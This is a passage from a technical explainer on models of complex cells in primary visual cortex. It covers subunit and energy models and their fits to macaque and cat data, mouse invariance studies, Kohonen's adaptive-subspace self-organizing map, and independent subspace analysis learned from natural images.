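Identical subunits at different positions would produce extra filters in this way. Sliding only the stripes of a Gabor filter keeps it roughly in the plane of its quadrature pair, but sliding the whole filter also moves its window, which takes it out of that plane. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell with five quadrature pairs side by side and ran the same analysis on it. They found two strong filters in the middle of the receptive field and weaker ones concentrated near its edges, much like the filters of the real cells.

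In 2015 Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli built this idea into the fitting in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*. Their model copies one filter to every position, passes each output through the same curve, and adds the results with weights that depend on position. A second set of copies, with its own filter and curve, handles suppression. Vintch and colleagues fitted the model to 52 cells from the bar recordings of Rust and colleagues and to 38 new macaque cells tested with a grid of random pixels. The table gives the average correlation between the models' predicted spike counts and the actual counts on data not used for fitting.

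| Model | Random bars | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy model, with an added suppressive pair | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Filters from spike-triggered covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Shifted copies of one subunit per channel | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The correlations are low partly because the same stimulus doesn't always produce the same number of spikes. For 21 cells, Vintch and colleagues estimated a ceiling on the correlation by predicting the response to one showing of a stimulus from the average of 19 other showings. The subunit model reached 76% of this ceiling and the covariance model 49%.

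The energy model's average scores include simple cells, which the model can't describe, so they don't measure how well it describes complex cells alone.

For one example complex cell shown random bars, the energy model scored 0.41 and the subunit model 0.42. For another, shown random pixels, the scores were 0.28 and 0.54.

The covariance model fitted the training data better than the subunit model did, but it has many more parameters, and on new data it kept only 67% of its training score, compared with 96% for the subunit model. Vintch and colleagues accept that it could match the subunit model given longer recordings. Shifted copies therefore describe these cells compactly, but this doesn't prove that the cells contain them. Some independent support comes from *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, whose method does not force the subunits to be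 copies of each other. It gave eight subunits for a complex cell and four for a simple cell, and within each cell they were roughly shifted versions of one another.

### Squares or a maximum?

The evidence supports the energy model's squaring better than its limit of two filters. When Vintch and colleagues replaced their fitted curves with second-order polynomials, the predictions for the pixel data did not get significantly worse.

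Spike counts, however, show only indirectly how a cell combines its inputs, because a cell fires only when its membrane voltage crosses a threshold. An electrode inside the cell measures the voltage directly. In 2004, Ilan Lampl, David Ferster and colleagues recorded this way from complex cells in cats while flashing two bars separately and then together. In many cells, the response to both bars was close to the larger of the two single responses and well below their sum, as if the cell took a maximum. Ian Finn and Ferster reported more variety in 2007, with some cells closer to a maximum and others closer to a sum. Either rule would make a cell tolerant of changes in position, so tolerance alone doesn't show which rule a cell follows.

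### Two classes or a continuum?

In the energy model, complex cells are a separate class from simple cells, with their own computation. The usual test of this distinction measures a cell's response to a drifting grating and divides the amplitude of the response at the grating's frequency by the mean response. An ideal energy unit has a ratio of 0 because its response is steady. A single filter with negative outputs set to zero has a ratio of $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The example cells of Rust and colleagues come close to these values, with 0.1 for the complex cell and 1.51 for the simple cell.

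In some studies the scores form two clusters, which supports two classes of cell, but other researchers argue for a continuum. The fitted models support a continuum. Rust and colleagues found filters typical of complex cells inside simple cells, and in their model a cell's sensitivity to phase depends on how much weight these filters have relative to the spike-triggered average. In the fits by Vintch and colleagues, more complex cells tend to pool their subunits over a larger region. Simple and complex cells probably don't perform two different computations, though the labels may still be useful for the two ends of the continuum.

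### Does only the length matter?

A cell whose plane has been recovered correctly may still respond to more than the length of the projection. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms of Feature Selectivity and Invariance in Primary Visual Cortex*, tested this by showing Gaussian noise to six anesthetized cats. They fitted a model that doesn't require perpendicular filters or squaring, and described each cell's subspace in polar coordinates. The radius is the norm, which is the pattern's contrast, and the angle is the direction within the subspace.

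They measure invariance as the range of directions that can produce the same response with less than twice the contrast needed in the cell's most sensitive direction. For the energy model, this range is the full 360 degrees. For a single linear filter, a pattern at angle $\psi$ from the best one needs $1/\cos\psi$ times the contrast. This factor stays below 2 up to 60 degrees on either side, so the range is 120 degrees.

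Almasi and colleagues found that invariance to phase is often only partial, and that many complex cells remain sensitive to which side of an edge is bright. A pattern and its negative have projections of equal length, so length alone does not fully describe these cells' responses. Almasi and colleagues also found more tolerance for changes in orientation and stripe width than the standard model allows. When a cell's filters differ in orientation, rotating the projection within the subspace tilts the pattern as well as shifting it, so the projection's direction no longer represents phase alone. Lian, Almasi and colleagues also conclude in *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* that the energy model describes only some complex cells.

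Work on mice has moved further from the two-filter model. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed awake mice 5,100 natural images while imaging thousands of neurons, and trained a neural network to predict the responses. They used the network to find each neuron's best image. They then searched for 20 images, as different from each other as possible, that the network predicted would each produce at least 85% of the best response. For a simulated complex cell, this search found Gabor patterns in different phases. When they showed the mice images found this way for real neurons, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, across 500 neurons in eight mice.

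Only a small subset of the real neurons behaved like the simulated complex cell. Many had what Ding and colleagues call bipartite invariance, which means they respond strongly when one part of the receptive field contains a fixed pattern and the other contains almost any crop of a particular texture, usually one with finer detail. Such neurons might help detect object boundaries. Ding and colleagues scored 10,228 neurons by how varied each neuron's 20 images were. The scores formed a continuous spectrum, with simulated simple and complex cells at opposite ends.

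Results from mice may not apply to cats and monkeys. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that receptive fields in mouse V1 differ from the Gabor-like ones of primates. But unlike most of the cat and monkey experiments, the search by Ding and colleagues could detect invariances that don't fit a small set of filters.

### From a subspace to a circuit

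These tests are consistent with describing the responses of many complex cells in cats and monkeys as a sum of roughly squared filter outputs. Two equally weighted filters are a good first approximation for some cells, but the evidence is against them as a general rule, and against complete insensitivity to phase.

Even if a complex cell computed exactly $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, recordings of its output couldn't reveal which perpendicular pair of filters in the plane the brain uses, or how many cells supply them. Lian and colleagues draw the energy model as four simple cells feeding one complex cell, two of opposite phase for each filter.

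They also describe two rival arrangements. In the first, simple and complex cells get separate input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Some complex cells receive thalamic input directly, but several studies found that most do not. In the second, complex cells get their properties mainly from connections within the cortex, which supply most of a cortical cell's input. Rust and colleagues' filters combine the effects of all these routes, including feedback.

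Evidence about the wiring requires data on the connections themselves. Ding and colleagues applied their method to the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with a map of the connections between the same neurons. Among excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1, cells tended to be more invariant than the cells that provided their input. This is the order Hubel and Wiesel proposed, but it doesn't yet show that pooling across those connections creates the invariance.

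## How does Kohonen's map learn invariant filters?

Adelson and Bergen chose the filters of their model by hand. In the mid-1990s the Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen found a way to learn similar filters from examples, by changing what each unit stores in his self-organizing map (SOM). An ordinary SOM is a grid of units, each with a list of weights the same size as the input. For each input, the unit with the closest weights wins, and it and its neighbors on the grid move their weights a little closer to that input (Horio and Yamakawa, 2007, *Handwritten Character Recognition Based on Relative Position of Local Features*). After many inputs, the units have spread out over the data and neighboring units have similar weights. But each unit stores a single point, and a grating and the same grating shifted by half a cycle are far apart as lists of brightness values, so they usually have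 different winners.

A subspace classifier stores a subspace for each class instead of a point. *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 1999) describes a version that projects an input $x$ onto each subspace and picks the class with the shortest residual, $x - \hat{x}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the projection. By Pythagoras, this is also the class with the longest projection. The basis for each subspace usually comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation among a class's examples. Zhang and colleagues consider the main advantage to be that one subspace can contain many transformed versions of a pattern. The drawback is that someone has to label the examples first.

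### One winner for a whole episode

Kohonen's adaptive-subspace self-organizing map (ASSOM) puts a subspace at every position on the grid and needs no labels. Unit $i$ has $H$ orthonormal basis vectors, often just two, and its response is the energy of the projection:

$$E_i(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} (b_h^i \cdot x)^2.$$

The training data come in episodes. An episode $S$ is a small set of transformed versions of one pattern, such as a patch of a picture at several nearby positions. Each unit adds up its energies over the episode, and the unit with the largest sum wins all of it:

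$$c = \arg\max_i \sum_{x \in S} E_i(x).$$

The winner and its neighbors then turn their subspaces toward the inputs. If every input has length one, the update that Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Subspace Sampling for Class Imbalance Processing*, set out is

$$b_h^i \leftarrow \left[I + \lambda\, g_{ci}\, \frac{x x^\top}{\|\hat{x}^i\|}\right] b_h^i .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate. In Kohonen's version, $g_{ci}$ is largest for the winner and falls with distance from it on the grid. After the update, the Gram–Schmidt procedure makes the basis orthonormal again without changing the subspace. It scales the first vector to length one, removes the second vector's component along the first, scales the remainder to length one, and so on.

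Since $xx^\top b_h = (b_h \cdot x)\,x$, the update adds a multiple of the input to each basis vector. For $b_h$, the multiple is proportional to $(b_h \cdot x)/\|\hat{x}\|$, the $h$-th coordinate of the projection's direction within the subspace. Learning therefore depends on this direction, even though the unit's output leaves it out.

Each step turns the subspace's axis along the projection toward the input, and leaves directions in the subspace perpendicular to that axis unchanged. If the input makes an angle $\alpha$ with the subspace, a small step turns the axis by about $\lambda g_{ci} \sin\alpha$. The turn is zero for an input already in the subspace and grows as the fit worsens. Without the division by $\|\hat{x}\|$, the turn would be about $\lambda g_{ci} \sin\alpha\cos\alpha$, which shrinks again for the worst fits. Lin and colleagues explain that Kohonen's group wanted the correction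 to grow with the error. The group also shrank every weight slightly before orthonormalizing and set the smallest ones to zero, because training was otherwise unstable.

### From shifted stripes to a quadrature pair

Suppose that the units competed for each pattern separately. One unit could then specialize in stripes at a phase of 0 degrees, another in stripes at 60 degrees and a third in stripes at 120 degrees, and each would be as sensitive to phase as a simple cell. A shared winner prevents this, because one unit has to learn from all three. The energy that it collects over the episode is

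$$\sum_{x \in S} E(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} b_h^\top M\, b_h, \qquad M = \sum_{x \in S} x x^\top,$$

which is largest when the basis spans the $H$ leading eigenvectors of $M$. If the transformed versions fill only $H$ dimensions, the best subspace contains all of them. Each projection is then as long as the input itself, so the response is the same for every version.

In this example, the patch is a whole number of cycles wide, and $C$ and $S$ are its cosine and sine patterns, each scaled to length one. Shifting the cosine by $\varphi$ gives $\cos\varphi\, C + \sin\varphi\, S$, so an episode with shifts of 0, 60 and 120 degrees contains $C$, $0.5C + 0.87S$ and $-0.5C + 0.87S$. The winning unit starts with the basis vectors $C$ and $0.6S + 0.8D$, where $D$ is a pattern perpendicular to both $C$ and $S$. The table shows what happens with a learning rate of 0.5, which is unrealistically high but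 keeps the example short.

| | Tilt from the plane of $C$ and $S$ | Energy at 0° | Energy at 60° | Energy at 120° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 53° | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.04 |
| After one episode | 31° | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 2.60 |
| After two episodes | 17° | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 2.87 |
| In the limit | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The unit at first responds about twice as strongly to the unshifted stripes as to the others, and ends up responding equally to all three. If its second vector had started as exactly $D$, that vector would have had zero output for every shift and would never have changed, but random starting weights make this very unlikely.

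Any orthonormal basis of the plane spanned by $C$ and $S$ is a quadrature pair, so the final basis is one even if it isn't $C$ and $S$. The Gram–Schmidt step makes the phase difference exactly 90 degrees, so a learned quadrature pair is not evidence that the brain needs one.

The shifted versions of most patterns span more than two dimensions. For example, a patch with 10-cycle stripes of strength 1 and 12-cycle stripes of strength 0.5 moves through four dimensions as it shifts, two for each stripe width. Over a balanced set of shifts, the plane for the 10-cycle stripes captures the most energy, $1/(1 + 0.25)$, or 80%. A two-dimensional unit therefore tends to settle on a narrow range of stripe widths even when the input contains many.

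### Translation, rotation and zoom

In *Emergence of invariant-feature detectors in the adaptive-subspace self-organizing map*, Kohonen (1996) trained the network on moving or randomly displaced patterns. The network formed a set of translation-invariant filters, although he had not specified a formula for them. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a wavelet-type representation, meaning that the filters are waves confined to part of the patch, like Gabor filters.

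When Kohonen rotated or zoomed the pictures during learning instead, other kinds of filters formed. The example with shifted stripes suggests what to expect. If $\theta$ is the angle around the center of the patch, rotating a pattern of $m$ spokes by $\delta$ gives

$$\cos(m(\theta - \delta)) = \cos(m\delta)\cos(m\theta) + \sin(m\delta)\sin(m\theta),$$

so two spoke patterns a quarter of a cycle apart span every rotation. Zooming an image by a factor $s$ adds $\log s$ to the logarithm of each point's distance from the center. Rings that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale therefore play the same part for zoom, apart from effects at the edge of the patch.

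Kohonen, Kaski and Lappalainen (1997), in *Self-Organized Formation of Various Invariant-Feature Filters in the Adaptive-Subspace SOM*, found that different groups of units specialize in different transformations when the input contains several kinds. Neighboring units on the map also become tuned to similar features. The network can therefore separate the transformations on its own, at least when they occur at different times. An episode that mixed shifts with rotations would generally need a larger subspace.

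Horio and Yamakawa tested how well such a map ignores position. They trained 100 units, each with two basis vectors, on 7-by-7-pixel images of lines, and the units became arranged by orientation. Thicker or slightly shifted lines activated much the same units as the original lines, though with different strengths.

Horio and Yamakawa then used the map to recognize digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their program cut 19 small patches from each digit and compared them with stored templates. With five templates per digit, its accuracy was 66.9% using the raw patches and 90.0% using the map's responses to them. Comparing whole images directly gave an accuracy of 84.3%. Horio and Yamakawa think the raw patches did badly because the strokes shifted inside them, which fits the idea that the map's invariance was useful.

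Rotating the test digits by 30 degrees, however, cut accuracy from 93.2% to 68.8% with 20 templates per digit. Horio and Yamakawa attribute the drop to how their program places the patches. The map probably contributed too, since its units were selective for orientation and had learned invariance only to position.

### A classifier for handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues built a digit reader from ten ASSOMs, one for each numeral. They used 20,000 handwritten numerals from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as black-and-white images of 25 by 20 pixels, and kept half for testing. In the main version, each map had 64 units with two components each, so the system had 640 planes in a 500-dimensional space.

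To classify a digit, the system has each map reconstruct it as a weighted average over the map's 64 units, with the most weight on the units that fit best. It then picks the numeral whose map has the smallest reconstruction error. It was right on 99.3% of the training digits and over 97% of the test digits. It could also reject a digit when the two smallest errors were too close together. When it rejected 10% of the test digits, it misread fewer than 50 of the remaining 9,000, or less than 0.5% of the full test set.

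These results are good for a system that works directly on pixels, but they barely test the use of episodes, because Zhang and colleagues presented the digits one at a time and chose a winner for each. Each plane therefore covers the variation among digits that already look alike. The researchers also replaced Kohonen's update, which they considered slow and prone to instability, with small autoencoders whose hidden units apply a mild nonlinearity. The resulting basis vectors are only approximately orthogonal.

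### Faster learning rules

Part of the slowness comes from computing the update formula exactly as written. A program that builds the matrix in brackets and multiplies a basis vector by it needs about $n^2$ multiplications for an input with $n$ pixels. Zheng, Laurent and Lefebvre (2006), in *On the Basis Updating Rule of Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map (ASSOM)*, write the change as a scaled copy of the input, which makes the number of multiplications proportional to $n$. For a 20 by 20 pixel patch, this cuts the multiplications per basis vector from 160,000 to fewer than a thousand. They reduce the computation further by updating once per episode, adding a weighted sum of all its patterns to each basis vector. The maps still formed ordered, invariant filters, and learning was much faster.

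Zheng, Lefebvre and Laurent (2008), in *Fast-Learning Adaptive-Subspace Self-Organizing Map*, applied two fast versions of Kohonen's map to photographs from ten categories. They describe each image by the accumulated activity of a map's units, and favor training a separate map for each category over sharing one. McGlinchey and Fyfe (1998), in *Fast formation of invariant feature maps*, use a learning rule that converges to an orthonormal basis without a separate orthonormalizing step.

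### Episodes, dimensions and single winners

Even with faster arithmetic, the invariance comes from how the episodes are built. Whoever builds them decides which patterns count as versions of the same thing, and the network learns to ignore the differences among those patterns. This is a form of supervision, though a weaker one than class labels. Chandrapala and Shi (2014), in *The generative Adaptive Subspace Self-Organizing Map*, point out that the need for this supervision makes the method hard to use on natural image sequences, where nobody has marked the start and end of each episode.

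Their solution is to treat the winner as a hidden state that usually persists from one input to the next. They report performance comparable to the original ASSOM on an unlabeled sequence of images generated by simulated eye movements. Chandrapala and Shi (2016), in *Invariant feature extraction from event based stimuli*, adapt the method to a camera that reports only changes in brightness. For a map of $R$ units, the probability that the same unit accounts for two successive inputs separated by a time $\Delta t$ is

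$$1 - \rho + \frac{\rho}{R}, \qquad \rho = 1 - e^{-\Delta t/\tau}.$$

With 64 units and $\tau$ = 100 milliseconds in the first layer, this probability is about 91% for a gap of 10 milliseconds and 6% for a gap of 300. The boundaries between episodes are now probabilistic. The map still learned pairs of Gabor-like filters, but it requires its inputs in their natural order, so it couldn't learn this way from shuffled still images.

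The number of dimensions, $H$, is also fixed in advance and is normally the same for every unit. If $H$ is too small, some transformed versions of a pattern fall partly outside the subspace, and the response is only partly invariant. If $H$ is too large, the unit also responds to unrelated patterns and becomes less selective. When $H$ equals the number of pixels, every unit's energy is the squared length of the input, so all the units are identical.

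The competition assumes that each episode has one cause. Suppose that a patch contains a vertical and a horizontal grating of equal strength. The plane for either grating holds only half of the energy, but one unit still wins, and its update pulls it toward the mixture. After training, a later stage can read all the units at once, as Horio and Yamakawa's program does. But the learning rule does not test whether two planes together would account for the patch, whereas an additive code can rebuild an input from several active subspaces.

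## Do phase-invariant units emerge from still natural images?

Kohonen's map becomes phase-invariant because each training episode contains shifted versions of one pattern. In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer found similar units without episodes. They cut their patches from still photographs at random locations, so nothing in the data indicated which patches were versions of the same pattern.

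Independent subspace analysis (ISA) looks for subspaces whose norms are as statistically independent as possible. It fixes the number of filters in each subspace in advance and uses the norm as the output, so some of its results reflect these choices rather than the photographs.

### Independent components that aren't independent

ISA extends independent component analysis (ICA), which describes an image patch as a sum of patterns $b_i$, each multiplied by an amount $s_i$, so that $x = \sum_i b_i s_i$. ICA chooses the patterns so that the amounts are as independent as possible across many patches. If there are as many patterns as dimensions, each amount is the output of a filter, $s_i = w_i \cdot x$. For natural scenes, each filter responds to a small area, one orientation and a limited range of stripe widths, much like a simple cell.

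In practice the outputs still depend on each other. For patches with $n$ dimensions, ICA has $n^2$ weights to adjust, but full independence imposes infinitely many conditions. *Natural Image Statistics* (Hyvärinen, 2014) describes the main remaining dependence as a correlation of energies, in which the outputs of two filters are uncorrelated but their squares are correlated. If one output is far from zero, the other is more likely to be far from zero too, though its sign is unpredictable.

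ISA allows for this by dividing the filters into groups. Outputs may depend on others in the same group but should be independent of those in other groups. Hyvärinen and Hoyer took this idea from Jean-François Cardoso's multidimensional ICA and combined it with Kohonen's use of subspaces by assuming that the probability of a group's outputs depends only on their norm.

This assumption makes dependence within a group almost unavoidable. The Gaussian is the only distribution that looks the same in every direction and also has independent coordinates, and filter outputs for natural images are far from Gaussian. For a group of two, one suitable density is

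$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{3}{2\pi}\, e^{-\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

Both outputs have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but the variance of $s_2$ is 0.67 when $s_1$ is 0 and about 1.7 when $s_1$ is 2.

### What the likelihood rewards

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the training patches. For $T$ patches and $J$ groups $S_1, \dots, S_J$, its logarithm is

$$\log L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p\Big(\sum_{i \in S_j} (w_i \cdot x_t)^2\Big) + T \log |\det W|,$$

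where $W$ is the matrix of all the filters and $p$ gives the probability density of a group's outputs as a function of their energy. Before learning, Hyvärinen and Hoyer whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. They can then require the filters to be orthonormal, which makes the last term zero.

They suggest choosing $p$ so that its logarithm is $-\alpha e + \beta$, where $e$ is the group's norm and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Maximizing the likelihood then means minimizing the sum of all the norms. Because the filters are orthonormal, the energies for a patch always add up to the patch's squared length, so the norms can't all shrink together. Learning instead reduces the sum by concentrating each patch's energy in a few groups. This makes the norms sparse, meaning that each is near zero for most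 patches and occasionally large.

For example, suppose filters A and B respond to vertical stripes at two phases, and C and D to horizontal stripes at two phases. A vertical patch gives the outputs A = 3 and B = 4, and a horizontal patch gives C = 4 and D = 3. All other outputs are zero.

| Groups | Norms for the vertical patch | Norms for the horizontal patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 5 and 0 | 0 and 5 | 10 |
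| A with C, B with D | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 14 |

The first grouping has the smaller sum and therefore the higher likelihood. The program never moves filters between groups, but it can change their weights until the members of each group tend to be active together.

Rotating the basis within a group doesn't change the length of the projection, so the data can determine the subspace, but the filters in a published figure are only one of many equally good bases for it.

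### Why quadrature filters end up together

Suppose that a patch contains stripes of amplitude $A$ at a random phase $\varphi$, and that all phases are equally likely. The outputs of a quadrature pair are $s_1 = A\cos\varphi$ and $s_2 = A\sin\varphi$. Their average product is zero, so they are uncorrelated. The covariance of their squares is

$$\mathrm{cov}(s_1^2, s_2^2) = \tfrac18 E[A^4] - \tfrac14 \left(E[A^2]\right)^2,$$

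where $E$ stands for the average over patches. If every patch had stripes of the same amplitude, this would be negative, because $\sin^2\varphi$ falls whenever $\cos^2\varphi$ rises. The squares rise and fall together only if the amplitude varies enough from patch to patch. If one patch in ten has stripes of amplitude 1 and the rest have none, the correlation between the squares is about 0.29.

Natural photographs vary this much because they have large areas of almost no contrast, such as sky, and occasional sharp edges. An edge at a given orientation tends to activate both filters of the pair, in proportions that depend on the edge's exact position.

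Differences in lighting and contrast scale the whole patch, so they also make the energies of unrelated filters rise and fall together. To reduce this effect, later versions of the experiment first divide each patch by a measure of its overall contrast, such as its norm. This weakens the correlations between energies but doesn't remove them, and ISA then models the remaining correlations. After learning, squared outputs are much more strongly correlated within a subspace than between subspaces. The correlations between subspaces are not zero, so the independence the model assumes holds only approximately.

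The photographs are responsible for the shared tuning within a group, but the spread of phases comes partly from the orthonormality constraint. Filters with the same orientation, stripe width and position overlap heavily unless their phases differ by about 90 degrees. Once the likelihood favors a group with shared tuning, the constraint therefore keeps its filters from all having the same phase.

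### Forty subspaces from wildlife photographs

Hyvärinen and Hoyer used patches of 16 by 16 pixels from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted the mean brightness from each patch and used principal component analysis to reduce the data from 256 dimensions to 160. They then divided 160 filters into 40 subspaces of four dimensions each.

The filters in each subspace had roughly the same orientation and stripe width and slightly different positions, but their phases differed considerably. The norm was therefore selective for orientation and stripe width, as a single filter is, but far less sensitive to phase and somewhat tolerant of small shifts. Hyvärinen and Hoyer report that four-dimensional subspaces tolerated shifts much better than two-dimensional ones. This makes sense because sliding a whole Gabor pattern moves it out of the plane of one quadrature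 pair.

A larger run used 50,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, normalized for contrast and reduced to 256 dimensions, and produced 64 four-dimensional subspaces. The ten subspaces with the sparsest norms were all clearly tuned to orientation and stripe width. Some were almost completely insensitive to phase, but others kept some phase preference. The units covered all orientations fairly evenly, but most preferred fine stripes.

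Insensitivity to phase needs explaining only when it is combined with selectivity. The summed squares of a few filters with different phases are fairly steady even if the filters have random weights. But random filters don't share a preferred orientation and stripe width, so their total is not selective in the way a complex cell is.

ISA could also have learned subspaces that are invariant to orientation instead of phase. One such subspace is spanned by $g_x$ and $g_y$, the horizontal and vertical derivatives of a round, smooth blob. Each is a simple edge detector, the two are orthogonal, and $g_x\cos\alpha + g_y\sin\alpha$ is the same detector rotated by the angle $\alpha$. But the subspaces ISA learns from natural images are almost always invariant to phase. This bias comes from the photographs and is probably the strongest result of the experiment.

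Hyvärinen and Hoyer conclude that still images contain enough information to explain these properties of complex cells. The photographs contain edges at every phase, but nothing in them links the shifted versions of an edge. Video provides that link, and Hurri and Hyvärinen (2002), in *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, obtained pooling like that of complex cells by favoring outputs that stay steady over time. The brain could use either kind of evidence, and the success of ISA doesn't show which it uses.

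### Overlapping groups

In a second model, called topographic ICA, Hyvärinen and Hoyer replaced the separate groups with overlapping ones. They placed the filters on a grid and pooled each 3 by 3 block of neighbors, so that every filter belonged to nine groups. The log-likelihood for one patch becomes

$$\sum_i G\Big(\sum_j h(i,j)\,(w_j \cdot x)^2\Big),$$

where $h(i,j)$ is 1 for neighbors and 0 otherwise, and $G$ plays the part of $\log p$.

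Neighboring filters again came to share orientation, stripe width and approximate position, but differed greatly in phase. DeAngelis and colleagues found much the same arrangement in neighboring simple cells of the cat. In Kohonen's self-organizing map, by contrast, neighbors have similar weights. Topographic ICA arranges its filters by how strongly their energies are correlated. It can't use similarity of weights, because orthonormal filters are all equally far apart.

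### How large should a subspace be?

Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose the subspace size of four dimensions themselves. In 2007 Hyvärinen and Urs Köster tested this choice by comparing the likelihood of natural image patches under models with subspaces of different sizes. A model with one-dimensional subspaces is equivalent to ordinary ICA, so the comparison also tested whether grouping helps at all, and it helped considerably. In *Publications by topic*, Hyvärinen summarizes the paper as showing that ISA is a better statistical model of natural images than ICA.

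For patches of 24 by 24 pixels, the likelihood was highest with 32 dimensions per subspace, far more than the two in a quadrature pair. Subspaces of this size divide a 256-dimensional space into only eight units. The exact subspace size isn't very meaningful, though, because it depends a lot on how the researchers normalize contrast. If normalization leaves some shared contrast in the data, all the outputs still rise and fall together a little, and large groups can account for that even when their filters have little else in common. The comparison is good evidence for pooling filters rather than treating them singly, but it doesn't establish a natural group size.

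Hyvärinen and Köster also compared ways of pooling and found that squaring fitted best, which bears on whether the norm is the right summary of a subspace. Sinz and Bethge (2010), in *$L_p$-nested symmetric distributions*, study densities that depend on the outputs only through $\left(\sum_i |s_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. When $p = 2$, this is the ordinary norm, and rotating the outputs leaves the density unchanged. For any other $p$, swapping two outputs or changing their signs leaves the density unchanged, but rotating them generally does not, so the density has preferred axes. If squaring fits best, the data probably have no strongly preferred axes within the subspaces.

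### The direction in the model

In ISA, the density of a group's outputs depends only on their norm, so every angle within the subspace is equally likely, whatever the norm. Knowing an edge's strength therefore doesn't help predict its phase in this model.

The angles still matter, since the norms alone don't determine the patch. But ISA assumes that the angles of different subspaces are unrelated, so it can't represent relations between them, such as the alignment of phases at a sharp edge. When researchers combined norms from real images with random angles, the resulting patches looked only about as natural as patches generated by ICA. Fel and colleagues describe ISA's subspaces as the natural neural counterpart of their blocks, but they keep the direction and treat it as the internal geometry of a concept.

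### Learning which filters to pool

ISA forces every group to have the same size, every filter in a group to have the same weight, and every filter to belong to only one group. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, dropped these restrictions. In their model,

$$\log p(x) = -\sum_h \sqrt{\sum_i v_{hi}\,(w_i \cdot x)^2 + 1} \; - \log Z,$$

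and learning adjusts both the filters $w_i$ and the pooling weights $v_{hi}$, which can't be negative. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and there is no practical way to calculate it. Score matching avoids the problem by fitting the slope of $\log p$ with respect to the image. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the image, it drops out of the slope.

Köster and Hyvärinen trained the model on 20,000 whitened and contrast-normalized patches of 16 by 16 pixels, reduced to 120 dimensions. The model had 120 filters and 120 pooling units, and training took about 300 hours on a Pentium IV. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 possible connections between them ended up at or near zero. Each unit pooled a few filters with similar positions, orientations and stripe widths but different phases, as in ISA, so this result does not require fixed groups.

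The filters changed when the model learned them together with the pooling weights. In one version, Köster and Hyvärinen learned the filters first and held them fixed while training the pooling. The units became less sensitive to phase than single filters, but even the most invariant tenth still varied by about 40%. When they trained both layers together, the most invariant tenth became almost completely insensitive to phase. Selectivity for position, orientation and stripe width hardly changed in comparison. Filters that work well separately apparently need some adjustment to work well as a group.

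The model gave similar results on speech. Using 10,000 sound windows of 16 milliseconds each, it pooled filters with similar frequencies and slightly different timing. Some units combined as few as three filters.

Other results depended on choices that the data didn't determine. Köster and Hyvärinen had to keep each unit's pooling weights from growing or shrinking without limit. Fixing the sum of the weights gave a uniform population of units that each pooled a few filters. Fixing the sum of their squares gave two populations, one of which pooled more filters and was less selective for position.

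Allowing negative pooling weights made a bigger difference. With a symmetric function in place of the square root, some units combined one strong positive and one strong negative input. If the filter outputs are $a$ and $b$, the difference of their squares is $a^2 - b^2 = (a-b)(a+b)$, so these units effectively multiplied the outputs of two Gabor filters and were not phase-invariant edge detectors. An asymmetric function gave units with one or a few strong positive inputs and many weak negative ones, which might act as a form of contrast control.

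These versions also replaced squaring with a different function, so the sign of the weights may not explain the whole change. Köster and Hyvärinen acknowledge that the choice of function matters a great deal and is hard to justify on principle. They kept the non-negative model partly because it agrees best with complex cells, so that agreement is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the model for other reasons. Their independent argument for non-negative weights is that the energies of filter outputs in natural images have strong positive correlations.

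### Encoding covariance without groups

In 2009 Yan Karklin and Michael Lewicki obtained units like complex cells from a model that doesn't start with groups. Two patches of the same bark or grass can differ at every pixel and still look alike, because their brightness values vary in a similar way. Karklin and Lewicki's units describe this pattern of variation. The model treats a patch as a sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a covariance matrix $C$ that depends on the units' activities $y_j$:

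$$\log C = \sum_j y_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, b_k b_k^\top.$$

The $b_k$ are directions in image space that all the units share. Activity in unit $j$ increases the expected variance along $b_k$ if the weight $w_{jk}$ is positive and reduces it if the weight is negative. For each patch, the model infers a sparse set of activities that makes the patch probable.

If the directions are orthonormal, the log-probability of a patch is, up to a constant,

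$$-\tfrac12 \sum_k \left[a_k + e^{-a_k}(b_k \cdot x)^2\right], \qquad a_k = \sum_j y_j w_{jk}.$$

The patch affects the result only through its squared projections onto the directions. Every unit therefore responds equally to a patch and its negative, whatever images the model learns from. Karklin and Lewicki built in this part of the invariance by choosing a Gaussian with mean zero.

That choice doesn't guarantee full insensitivity to phase, because a unit could rely on a single direction, and its response would then rise and fall twice per cycle as a grating moved past. But after training on natural images, many units had positive weights for several directions with similar orientations and stripe widths, and responded steadily across phases. Others also had negative weights, such as for stripes at a different orientation, similar to the suppressive filters that Rust and colleagues found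 in macaques.

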